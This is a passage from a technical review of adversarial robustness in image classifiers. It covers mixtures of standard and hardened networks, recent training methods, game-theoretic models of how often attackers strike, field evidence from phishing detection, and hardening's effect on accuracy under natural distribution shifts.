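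The figures are rough. Three raters from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample, and people would surely misclassify a few of the 7,371 pictures that the raters did not see. The attack also targeted one hardened network, and attacking another would spoil different pictures.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This matters a good deal for judging how close networks are to people, but little to a defender, whose break-even share against the best standard model falls only from 7.3% to 6.8%.

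Attacks on hardened networks often fool people too, which suggests that these networks rely on some of the same image features as people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how far the resemblance goes. They searched an image generator for pictures on which two of four hardened ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one labelled a lion by one classifier and a race car by the other. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each.

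Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' result is less bad than it sounds, because their average had to be 50%. Each person chose between the answers of two models that disagreed, so exactly one model matched. The test does show that people largely agreed on these pictures and that no classifier consistently matched their choices.

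Seventeen other hardened classifiers, not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Earlier work cited by Reznik and colleagues found that when a hardened classifier and a standard one disagreed, people tended to side with the hardened one. So hardening seems to bring a classifier closer to human judgement, but a defender can't assume that a hardened classifier will answer as a person would.

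### Mixing a standard and a hardened network

Instead of improving one network, a defender can run two and average their probabilities. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, give the hardened network a weight α and the standard one the rest:

$$q_{\text{mixed}}(y\,|\,x)=(1-\alpha)\,q_S(y\,|\,x)+\alpha\,q_H(y\,|\,x)$$

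Here *q*_S and *q*_H are the probabilities from the standard and hardened networks. The mixture works because hardened networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose that α is 0.8 and both pictures below show a cat:

| Picture | Standard network (cat / dog) | Hardened network (cat / dog) | Mixture (cat / dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0 / 1 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.44 |
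| Ordinary | 1 / 0 | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.32 |

On the attacked picture, the standard network is completely fooled, but the hardened network is confident enough in the right answer to keep the combined model correct. On the ordinary picture, the hardened network favors the wrong answer by a very small margin, and the standard network corrects it. If hardened networks were equally confident in their right and wrong answers, giving the standard network enough weight to correct mistakes would also let an attacker use it to overturn right answers.

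In the average, the standard network can favour a wrong label by at most 1 − α, and the hardened network's lead is multiplied by α. The combined model therefore keeps the hardened network's answer whenever that lead is at least (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 in the example, whatever the attacker does to the standard network. If α is below one half, the required lead exceeds 1 and nothing is guaranteed. The method averages probabilities instead of raw scores because raw scores have no upper limit, so a fooled standard network could outweigh any lead.

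Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, widened the difference in confidence without training anything. Standard networks have the opposite habit from hardened ones, and their mistakes under attack can be more confident than their right answers on ordinary pictures. MixedNUTS therefore ignores the standard network's confidence and gives its chosen class a probability of 1. It then reshapes the hardened network's scores:

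1. Rescale the scores for each picture to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Shift them and push the low ones toward zero.
3. Raise what is left to a power, which was 4 on CIFAR-10, and multiply by a constant. A score of 2 becomes 16 while a score of 0.5 becomes 0.06, so clear winners pull away and close races end nearly tied.

A search over 512 combinations of settings then picks the one that least often lets the hardened network override the standard one when the hardened network is wrong on ordinary images. The chosen settings must also prevent the standard network from overriding at least 98.5% of the hardened network's correct answers under attack (99% on ImageNet). The search needs only about 1,000 images and one round of attacks on the hardened network.

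| Dataset | Standard part (clean / robust) | Hardened part | MixedNUTS | Clean gap recovered | Mixture beats hardened part at attack shares below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 37% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 49% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 35% | 71% |

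The last column assumes equal error costs. Few defenders expect attackers to alter more than half of their inputs, so almost anyone who would deploy the hardened network alone should prefer the mixture. The mixture also makes hardening worthwhile for more defenders. On CIFAR-100, the share of altered inputs needed to break even with the standard part falls from 27% for the hardened network to 17% for the mixture. The mixture recovered a third to a half of the clean accuracy lost to hardening and lost about one point of robust accuracy, which is evidence against the view that the task itself forces the whole loss.

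Adaptive smoothing, the earlier method, varies α from picture to picture. A small extra network detects signs of an attack and raises or lowers the hardened network's weight. Bai and colleagues proved that some rule for setting α would match both the standard network's clean accuracy and the hardened network's robust accuracy, provided that no altered picture could have come from two classes. Their proof uses a rule that depends on the correct label, so it shows that such a rule exists but not that anyone can learn it. An attacker can also try to make the extra network give the standard network more weight, so the researchers trained it against such attacks. They found it robust to the kinds of attack used in training, which is a weaker assurance than the fixed-weight guarantee.

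With the same two networks on CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy. Its expected loss is lower than that of MixedNUTS if attackers alter less than about 41% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, with a different hardened network, it reached 95.23% clean accuracy, 0.04 points above MixedNUTS, and 68.06% robust accuracy. The smallest gap to the best standard model that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 4.27 points, which equals the difference between 95.23% and 99.5%.

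Mixtures need careful testing, because a standard model that always assigns a probability of 1 to its chosen class gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked MixedNUTS using gradients from a smooth substitute for the whole mixture. When the substitute kept the reshaping step in full, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, and the gradient-free Square Attack broke 12 images that the other attacks had missed. When the gradient mostly bypassed that step, measured robust accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack broke no more images.

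Combining models takes extra computation on every input, attacked or not. MixedNUTS takes about 25% more operations per picture than its hardened part on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and twice as many on ImageNet, where the two networks are about the same size. One larger hardened network may not be a better use of that computation. When Bai and colleagues used the usual settings to train a TRADES network as large as their mixture, it was no better than the smaller one.

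### Training changes from 2026

The Robust Alignment method from April 2026 builds on the finding that using weaker perturbations on some training pictures barely reduces robustness. It also adds a new training penalty. The trainer makes two ordinary variations of a picture, such as a crop and a mirror image, attacks both, and blends the two attacked versions. The penalty applies when the network's output on this blend differs from the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked versions. It is meant to make the network's response change gradually as the picture does, so long as the final label stays the same.

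On a PreActResNet-18 without extra data, Wang and colleagues compared their method with the strongest of eleven earlier ones by combined score:

| Dataset | Earlier method, RPAT (clean / robust) | Robust Alignment (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.27% / 50.75% | 82.76% / 51.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.43% / 27.63% | 56.92% / 28.08% |

Clean and robust accuracy both improve, but by less than one point, and another earlier method still has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 84.06%. On a WideResNet-28-10, the basic version reached 87.54% clean and 51.76% robust accuracy. The network of the same design trained on generated images is about 5 points higher on clean accuracy and 16 on robust accuracy.

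Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, harden a network pretrained on ImageNet by changing few of its parameters. They first run adversarial training for one pass through the data and record how strongly each parameter responds. In a ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total response. They then train only the most responsive 5% within the main layers and freeze the rest.

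Setting the top 5% of parameters to zero in a fully hardened network cut its robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it to 39.48%. Zeroing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these parameters affect more than robustness.

| Hardening method, ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26% | 0% |
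| All parameters | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| LoRA | 79.51% | 38.63% |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 82.55% | 41.61% |

LoRA, a common way to save memory, freezes the network and trains small added matrices. The sparse method has higher clean and robust accuracy than LoRA. Compared with full adversarial training, it gains 0.45 points of robust accuracy but loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy, which is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than about 85% of inputs. On two other transformers, it was worse than full training on both measures. With the TRADES objective, it reached 87.00% clean accuracy, against 86.24% for full training, but lost 0.34 points of robust accuracy.

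It mainly saves memory, cutting peak use by 15% without changing training time. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that they have not eliminated the trade-off.

### The gap that remains

The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 give a rough ranking of the remedies by what they changed:

| Remedy | Compared with | Clean accuracy (points) | Robust accuracy (points) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures and longer training | Same design, CIFAR-10 only | +7.1 | +15.4 | Millions of generated pictures, much more training |
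| Larger network and more pictures | Efficient 79-million-parameter network | +0.6 | +2.1 | About five times the training computation or more |
| MixedNUTS | Its hardened part | +1.9 | −1.4 | 25% more computation per answer |
| Robust Alignment | Best earlier method by combined score | +0.5 | +0.9 | Extra work in each training step |
| Sparse fine-tuning | Full adversarial training | −2.5 | +0.5 | None; saves 15% of memory |

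Extra data accounts for most of the reduction in the clean accuracy gap. Measured against the best standard model, the gap fell from about 14 points for the WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone to 7 with generated images, and to 3.7 for the 2025 transformer. A defender who downloads a trained network needs no compute for training. Hardened models are much further behind on CIFAR-100, so a defender with many similar classes has the most to gain from a mixture of standard and hardened networks. On CIFAR-10, a mixture can now add less than it did in 2024, because the hardened network makes fewer mistakes that the standard one can correct.

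## How often attacks come, and whether hardening changes that

The break-even formula treats the attack share as fixed, but attackers choose whether to attack, and a hardened model makes attacking less rewarding. Samsinger and colleagues therefore modelled the choice as a game in which attacker and defender each pick the best action given what the other does.

### Two models and one attack

The defender deploys either a standard or a hardened model, and the model has to classify every input. The attacker controls a share of the inputs, ρ_max, and either alters all of them or leaves them alone. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The defender wants the model to get as many inputs right as possible. The attacker gains *G* for each altered input the model gets wrong, pays a penalty *F* for each one it gets right (a closed account, for example), and spends *K* on computing each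 alteration. If a share *A* of the alterations succeed, the attacker's average payoff per altered input is

$$AG-(1-A)F-K,\qquad\text{which is positive when}\qquad A>A^*=\frac{F+K}{G+F}.$$

The success rate *A* is one minus the model's robust accuracy. The best standard CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and the most robust one in Bunzel's count has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Suppose the attacker can reach 20% of inputs, gains 10 from each success, loses 5 from each failure, and spends 1 on each alteration. Attacking is then profitable if more than 40% of alterations succeed.

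| Defender's model | Attacker leaves inputs alone | Attacker alters 20% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.5% right; attacker gets 0 | 79.6% right; attacker gets 9.0 per altered input |
| Hardened | 93.6% right; attacker gets 0 | 89.9% right; attacker loses 2.3 per altered input |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. The attacker gains by attacking a standard model, and the defender then gains by hardening it. Once the model is hardened, the attacker does better to stop, and the defender then does better to return to the standard model.

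The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other side nothing to gain by switching:

$$\Pr(\text{standard model})=\frac{r_H-(1-A^*)}{r_H-r_S}\qquad\quad \Pr(\text{attack})=\frac{\rho^*}{\rho_{\max}}$$

In the example, the defender deploys the standard model 20% of the time, which brings the attacker's average success rate to exactly 40%. The attacker attacks 36% of the time, which brings the average attack share to the break-even share of 7.3%. At that share, either model gets 92.3% of inputs right.

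The attack share in this equilibrium doesn't depend on the attacker's costs. If the penalty for a failed attack doubles to 10, attacking is worthwhile only above a 55% success rate, and the defender can use the standard model 40% of the time. Attackers still alter 7.3% of inputs, because at that share the defender is indifferent between the models. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real opponents settle into such an equilibrium, since a small change by one side makes the other switch completely.

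### Cheap attacks and limited reach

Samsinger and colleagues think that failed attacks usually carry almost no penalty, because most go unpunished, and that computing costs are small next to the gain. If a success earns 10, a failure costs nothing and each alteration costs 0.01, attacking is profitable whenever more than 0.1% of alterations succeed. The hardened model gets 24.7% of altered inputs wrong, so a rational attacker alters every input within reach, whichever model is running. Hardening lowers the attacker's earnings per altered input from 9.99 to 2.46 but doesn't reduce the number of attacks.

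Even so, the defender may be right not to harden. The attack share now equals the attacker's reach, so hardening lowers expected loss only if that reach exceeds 7.3%. At a reach of 1%, which Samsinger and colleagues call realistic but did not measure, the standard model is clearly the better choice.

Their game also charges the attacker for preparation, such as studying the target or training a copy of its model, even if no attack follows. A real attacker can avoid this cost by not preparing. If preparation costs 10,000, the attacker in this example needs about 1,000 altered inputs to recover that cost against the standard model and about 4,060 against the hardened one. Hardening could therefore deter attackers who can submit only a few thousand inputs, but not those who can submit many more.

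### More kinds of attack, and attackers who count their earnings

In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) extended the game to any number of models and attacks, and to attackers who know everything, something or nothing about the defender's model. They ran four attacks in several variations on three network architectures, each trained in two ways. This produced 300 combinations of accuracy, robustness and computation required, which they used to solve the game for a wide range of payoffs.

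Some cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed as impractical, such as a single alteration that works on many pictures or alterations computed in a few steps on another model, turned out to be worthwhile for some attackers. If a successful attack gains 10 and a failed one carries no penalty, an attack that succeeds 10% of the time and costs 0.1 earns an average of 0.9 per input, while one that succeeds 25% of the time and costs 2 earns 0.5. A defender who tests with only the strongest attack can therefore misjudge which attacks to expect. Merkle and colleagues also concluded that a rational defender would hide as much of the system as possible.

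These games assume that every success earns the attacker the same amount. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, dropped that assumption for data such as bank transactions, where small changes can be easy to notice. A fraudster is limited by the expense of a change, such as getting a different type of payment card, and can justify spending more to steal $2,000 than to steal $200.

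They therefore compared two kinds of attacker. One has the same budget for every input. The other alters an input only if the gain minus the cost is at least some margin τ, so the budget for an input *x* is

$$\varepsilon(x)=\text{gain}(x)-\tau .$$

With a margin of zero, this attacker spends up to $20 to get a $20 fraud through and up to $2,000 for a $2,000 fraud. A defender who trains against a fixed budget of $100 prepares for attacks on the $20 transaction that cost too much for anyone to attempt, and leaves the $2,000 transaction open to any attack that costs more than $100.

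Kireev and colleagues designed an attack that changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that moves the classifier's score furthest per dollar. It runs the model thousands of times, too many for use during training, so for training they replaced the set of affordable changes with a larger, simpler region that contains it, in which PGD works. They tested on Twitter bot accounts, about 600,000 financial transactions and about 300,000 home-loan applications. Training against attackers with a fixed budget could make a model less robust to profit-seeking attackers, but training against profit-seeking attackers worked well against both.

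A defender using this method doesn't need to know an attacker's exact costs, only a lower bound on them. If the real costs are higher, the protection still holds, although the defender may have given up more clean accuracy than necessary.

### When the defender moves first

A company that deploys a model for months commits to that model first, and attackers can study it before they act. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that any test that gives the attacker full access to the model assumes the defender moves first, though many papers leave that assumption unstated.

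Moving first can help the defender if the penalty for a failed attack is large. In the example with a penalty of 5, an attacker who can see which model is deployed attacks only the standard one. The defender therefore hardens and gets 93.6% of inputs right, compared with 92.3% when neither side can see the other's choice. Because hardening prevents the attacks, it is worthwhile at any reach above 5.9%, instead of 7.3%. If the penalty is close to zero, seeing the hardened model does not deter attackers, and the threshold stays at 7.3%.

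The defender could do better still by announcing that it will choose models at random, using the standard one slightly less than 20% of the time. Attacking would then not be worthwhile, and the defender would get about 94.8% of inputs right. This works only if attackers can't tell which model is running; otherwise they will attack whenever it is the standard one.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that openness usually costs the defender a little. Their attacker can't query the defender's model, so computes alterations on another model and hopes that they carry over. Across nine attacks and 181 models, alterations usually worked best when both models were standard or both were hardened. With one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, the defender's error rates on ImageNet were:

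| Attacker's own model | Standard defender | Hardened defender |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who can keep the choice of model secret does best by using a standard model 21.5% of the time. The attacker then can't be sure which model is in use, and the error rate is 36.07%. A defender who has to reveal the choice picks a hardened model, the attacker also picks a hardened model, and the error rate is 36.41%. Revealing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. The defender can't deter attacks in this game, because the attacker alters every input and loses nothing when an attack fails.

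The results also suggest that earlier tests overstated the robustness of hardened models, because the attackers in those tests used only standard models to compute their alterations. On CIFAR-10, when attackers used a hardened model instead, the extra error that the best attack caused in hardened targets rose from 4.61 to 17.19 points.

The same switch can make hardening pointless. When the attacker used a hardened CIFAR-10 model to compute the VNI-FGSM attack, defenders' standard models misclassified 29.8% of altered pictures and their hardened models 29.5%. The hardened models also misclassified 12.3% of ordinary pictures, against 6.0% for the standard ones. Against that attack alone, hardening would reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than about 95% of inputs. A defender can't assume the attack will be this weak, though, because LGV, another attack computed on the same hardened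 model, made standard models misclassify 91.9% of altered pictures.

### Unequal costs and unknown payoffs

Samsinger and colleagues assume that an error on an attacked input causes the defender the same loss as an error on an ordinary one. In the mixed equilibrium the attack share equals the break-even share, so changing the ratio of these losses changes how often attacks come. If errors on attacked inputs cause ten times the loss, attackers alter only 0.8% of inputs, because the defender would harden if they altered more. If errors on ordinary inputs cause ten times the loss, the break-even share is 43.9%, which exceeds the attacker's 20% reach, so the defender never hardens.

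The game also requires both sides to know the payoffs and the attacker's reach, which Samsinger and colleagues admit nobody knows in practice. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes earlier work that instead used a Bayesian game, in which each side has only probabilities for the other's payoffs. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls the usual measures of an attacker's costs highly stylised and attributes the choice between distance measures such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞ mostly to research convention.

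Vorobeychik also notes that in spam, malware and intrusion detection, only the senders of malicious inputs have a reason to evade the detector. The attack share in these tasks therefore can't exceed the share of malicious inputs, which is easier to estimate.

Defenders may not know whether an attacker is present. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) studies this problem for software agents that defend computer networks. Suppose an attacker is present 1% of the time, an attack triggers an alert half the time, and harmless activity triggers one 5% of the time. After an alert, the chance that an attacker is present is only about 9%. The paper found that agents trained against the best-informed attacker learned worse strategies than they could have, partly because every needless response does some harm. Image classification is a very different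 setting, but the defender there also gives something up to guard against an attacker who may not be present.

### What attackers do in the field

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

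They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to compare web pages with the pages of well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and passed 9,174 uncertain ones to human analysts. Two of the researchers had to go through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. At that rate the whole set would contain about 200, or at most roughly 0.1% of the month's inputs. But pages that fooled the detector completely never reached the analysts, so attackers may have evaded it much more often.

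The 100 pages used simple tricks, often several at once. Attackers changed the style of the company name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and 13 pages had no logo. These changes are far larger than 8/255 per pixel, so robust accuracy at that budget doesn't measure how well a model would handle them. Apruzzese and colleagues think the attackers probably didn't compute gradients, but they can't rule it out, because a finished page doesn't show how the attacker made it.

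A classifier may also receive only a small part of the malicious traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as four layers, which check in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal behaviour and forbidden content. The content classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. The first layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many attacks need, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible. These defences reduce the attacker's reach, and in the game the choice to harden depends largely on that reach.

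Attacks also take work that computing costs don't include. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two used the fewest queries but finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because they waited to see their rivals' results. A solo contestant came third after 12 days and 608 queries.

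An attacker can also hide a phishing page from the classifier, and hardening does nothing against this tactic. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026) reports on a system for finding phishing campaigns that hide their content from detectors. In a six-month study, the system started from 600 difficult web addresses and found 192,407 more, 92% of which at least one scanning engine later flagged as malicious.

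A phishing page that gets past the detector earns money only if a person believes it. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, studied how people respond to pages that evade detectors. If removing a logo fools the model but makes visitors suspicious, it also lowers the attacker's gain.

### No base rate for computed alterations

There is no base rate for small, computed alterations to the inputs of deployed classifiers. The phishing logs cover one company's uncertain cases in a single month, the incident database holds only what people chose to report, and PhishLumos counted addresses but gives no total traffic for comparison. Similar figures are also missing for fraud, malware and content moderation.

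Attackers' current methods are also a poor guide to how they would respond to a better defence. They have little reason to compute gradients while blurring a logo works. If defenders learned to handle blurred logos, computed alterations might become the easiest option left and make up a larger share of attacks.

A defender can still work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. With the two CIFAR-10 models and an attack share of 0.1%, hardening lowers expected loss only if an error on an attacked input causes more than about 78 times the loss of an error on an ordinary one. At 1%, the ratio falls to about 8. Where only malicious senders alter their inputs, the defender can put an upper limit on the attack share by having people check a random sample of traffic. If they find nothing malicious in 3,000 inputs, the malicious share is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.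 That limit applies only to the period of the sample, and only if the people checking can recognise a malicious input.

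## Whether worst-case training lowers error on real data without an attacker

Even if attacks are too rare to justify hardening a model, hardening could be worthwhile if it also reduced errors on unattacked inputs, such as pictures from a new camera or of a foggy street. The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss only for small changes to an input, and most real changes are larger, so only tests on real data can show whether hardening reduces these errors.

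### Accuracy above the trend and accuracy gained

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard networks, 86 that developers had tried to make more robust through adversarial training or other methods, and 30 trained on much more data. Most conditions were synthetic, but seven used unmodified images. These included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes.

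Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to the standard networks, after rescaling the accuracies to keep the line's predictions below 100%. The fit had an r² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, where 1 means that every network lies exactly on the line. A network that does better on new photographs may therefore do so only because it is more accurate overall. To separate overall accuracy from robustness to new data, Taori and colleagues defined two measures. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on the new data lies above the line. Relative robustness is how much a modification to the model changes its accuracy on the new data.

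With *a* for clean accuracy, *s* for accuracy on the new data and *b*(*a*) for the line's prediction, the two measures for a hardened model are

$$\text{effective robustness}=s_H-b(a_H)\qquad\quad\text{relative robustness}=s_H-s_S .$$

On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the accurate networks that lay clearly above the line predicting accuracy on new photographs from clean accuracy had been trained on much more data, and they gained only about two points or less. On ImageNetV2, robustness to synthetic alterations had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness, which is the gain above that line. A hardened model on the line does worse on new photographs than the network it replaced because its clean accuracy is lower.

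### Neighbouring video frames

Neighbouring video frames look nearly identical to a person, so the differences between them are the natural changes in these tests most like small alterations. For clips from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, Taori and colleagues scored each network on one "anchor" frame, then on the frame it handled worst among the anchor and up to ten neighbours on either side. The table gives average results in percentage points.

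| Measure | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Effective robustness, all hardened models | +6.7 | +4.9 |
| Effective robustness, hardened ResNet-50s | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| Relative robustness, hardened ResNet-50s | −8.5 | −0.7 |

The hardened networks did better than their clean accuracy predicted, yet they got fewer frames right than the ordinary ResNet-50. Both can be true because hardening had lowered their accuracy on the anchor frames, and a less accurate network also does worse on the neighbours. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the line, the two measures are linked by

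$$\text{relative robustness}=\text{effective robustness}-\big(b(a_S)-b(a_H)\big).$$

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the term in brackets must be 12.8 points, since 4.3 − 12.8 = −8.5. If the ordinary network gets 65% of the worst frames right, for example, the hardened one gets 56.5%. An ordinary network only as accurate as the hardened one on the anchor frames would get 52.2%. Hardening therefore recovered 4.3 of the 12.8 points lost through lower accuracy on the anchor frames.

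A defender should judge hardening by relative robustness, because the choice is between the hardened network and the ordinary one, and nobody would deploy an ordinary network with 52.2% accuracy. The result is also stronger evidence against hardening than it first appears, because the hardened ResNet-50s lost even though scoring each clip by its worst frame favours networks with stable answers.

Effective robustness is more useful to someone developing training methods. It shows that hardening makes answers more stable across frames, which would become a real gain if hardening reduced clean accuracy less. For the ResNet-50s, the 12.8-point loss would have to shrink by about two thirds.

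The one clear exception was on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. One adversarially trained network, whose design also filters noise out of its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it got more pictures right than its unmodified version. Earlier work cited in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders, 2020) found that adversarial training makes networks rely less on texture. That may explain the improvement, since a painting of a dog keeps the dog's shape but loses the texture of its fur.

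### Tests of 706 hardened models

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has since confirmed much of this in a larger test of 706 models, nearly all of them hardened, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The test covered eight natural changes to the data, such as recollected test sets, and 15 synthetic corruptions, such as blur and snow. For most of these changes, clean accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on the changed data with an r² above 0.9. The predictions were weaker for noise, fog, contrast and a few of the natural test sets.

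Li and colleagues fitted these lines mainly to hardened models, so the results show how hardened models compare with one another, not with standard models. For a defender choosing between two hardened models, clean accuracy is a good guide to which will do better on unfamiliar data.

They also measured robust accuracy on the changed data, which Taori and colleagues had not done. It fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks and 27 points on ImageNet, and the most robust models tended to lose the most. This matters for the break-even share, because attackers in the field alter the pictures a defender really receives, not benchmark ones. The table compares the 2023 record holder on CIFAR-10 with CARD-Deck, a method designed for corrupted pictures that offers almost no resistance to attacks:

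| CIFAR-10 data | CARD-Deck (clean / robust) | Hardened network (clean / robust) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 96.5% / 1.0% | 93.2% / 70.7% | 4.5% |
| Changed data, average | 83.5% / 0.5% | 76.0% / 44.4% | 14.6% |

In the second row, "clean" means that nobody attacked the pictures. With equal error costs, hardening needs about three times as many attacks to be worthwhile on the changed data, because the accuracy gap more than doubles and the hardened network loses more than a third of its robust accuracy. A defender who calculates the break-even share from benchmark figures will therefore probably underestimate it.

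Li and colleagues also extended the trend to a hypothetical ImageNet model with perfect robust accuracy on the original test set, and predicted that its robust accuracy on changed data would be only 43%. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that using the usual hardening methods to raise robust accuracy on the original test set will not fix the problem.

### Corruptions and the size of the budget

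Synthetic corruptions give the clearest evidence about how the perturbation budget affects performance on unattacked data. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets and tested them on 15 corruptions at five severity levels. The four groups of corruptions were noise, blur, weather (such as fog and snow) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression).

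The standard network classified 74.6% of the corrupted images correctly. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but training with the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than standard training. Beyond a certain budget, the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the added stability.

This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training could sharply lower accuracy on corrupted images, especially those altered by fog or contrast changes. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used published hardened networks without adjusting the perturbation budget.

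Even at its best, worst-case training should be compared with simpler methods. Kireev and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with random Gaussian noise, which doesn't require generating attacks during training. The last column gives the share of incoming pictures that must be corrupted before each network makes fewer errors than the standard one, assuming that no one attacks and all errors are equally harmful.

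| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Worthwhile above this corrupted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | – |
| ℓ∞ attacks, budget 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% | 18% |
| ℓ2 attacks, best budget | 93.6% | 83.4% | 15% |
| Noise on every picture | 92.5% | 80.5% | 31% |
| Noise on half the pictures | 93.2% | 85.0% | 15% |

Adding noise to half the training images gave the best accuracy on corrupted data. The comparison somewhat favours noise training, because three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise. When Kireev and colleagues compared the methods by type of corruption, noise training did much better than ordinary training on noise but worse on weather and digital effects. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget did better than ordinary training on all four types.

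Noise training and adversarial training differ in which alterations they train on. In a picture with 3,072 values, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nearly always has an ℓ2 length close to 2.8, so a network trained only on noisy pictures is almost never trained on anything nearer to the original. One such network had its lowest loss at almost exactly the noise level used in training, and a higher loss on pictures with less noise or none. Leaving half the pictures clean fixes this. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it searches the whole region inside the budget.

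The gains nearly vanished on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures. Training with ℓ2 attacks raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 47.5% to 48.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 86.3%. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, saw a similar pattern in 20 adversarially trained ResNets on the full ImageNet. The ratio of accuracy on corrupted pictures to clean accuracy was about the same for hardened and standard networks, so a hardened network that keeps 80% of the standard network's clean accuracy also keeps about 80% of its accuracy on corrupted pictures.

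The budgets that help with corruptions are too small to stop a serious attacker, so a defender can't count on both benefits from one model. Li and colleagues tested PLAT, a CIFAR-10 network from Kireev and colleagues' line of work that was trained against small alterations measured by how different they look. PLAT had 94.7% accuracy on clean data and 80.3% on changed data, while a network of the same design trained against standard PGD attacks had 83.4% and 64.6%. Under attack at 8/255, PLAT classified 0.1% of pictures correctly and the PGD-trained network 49.4%.

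### Changes unlike the ones in training

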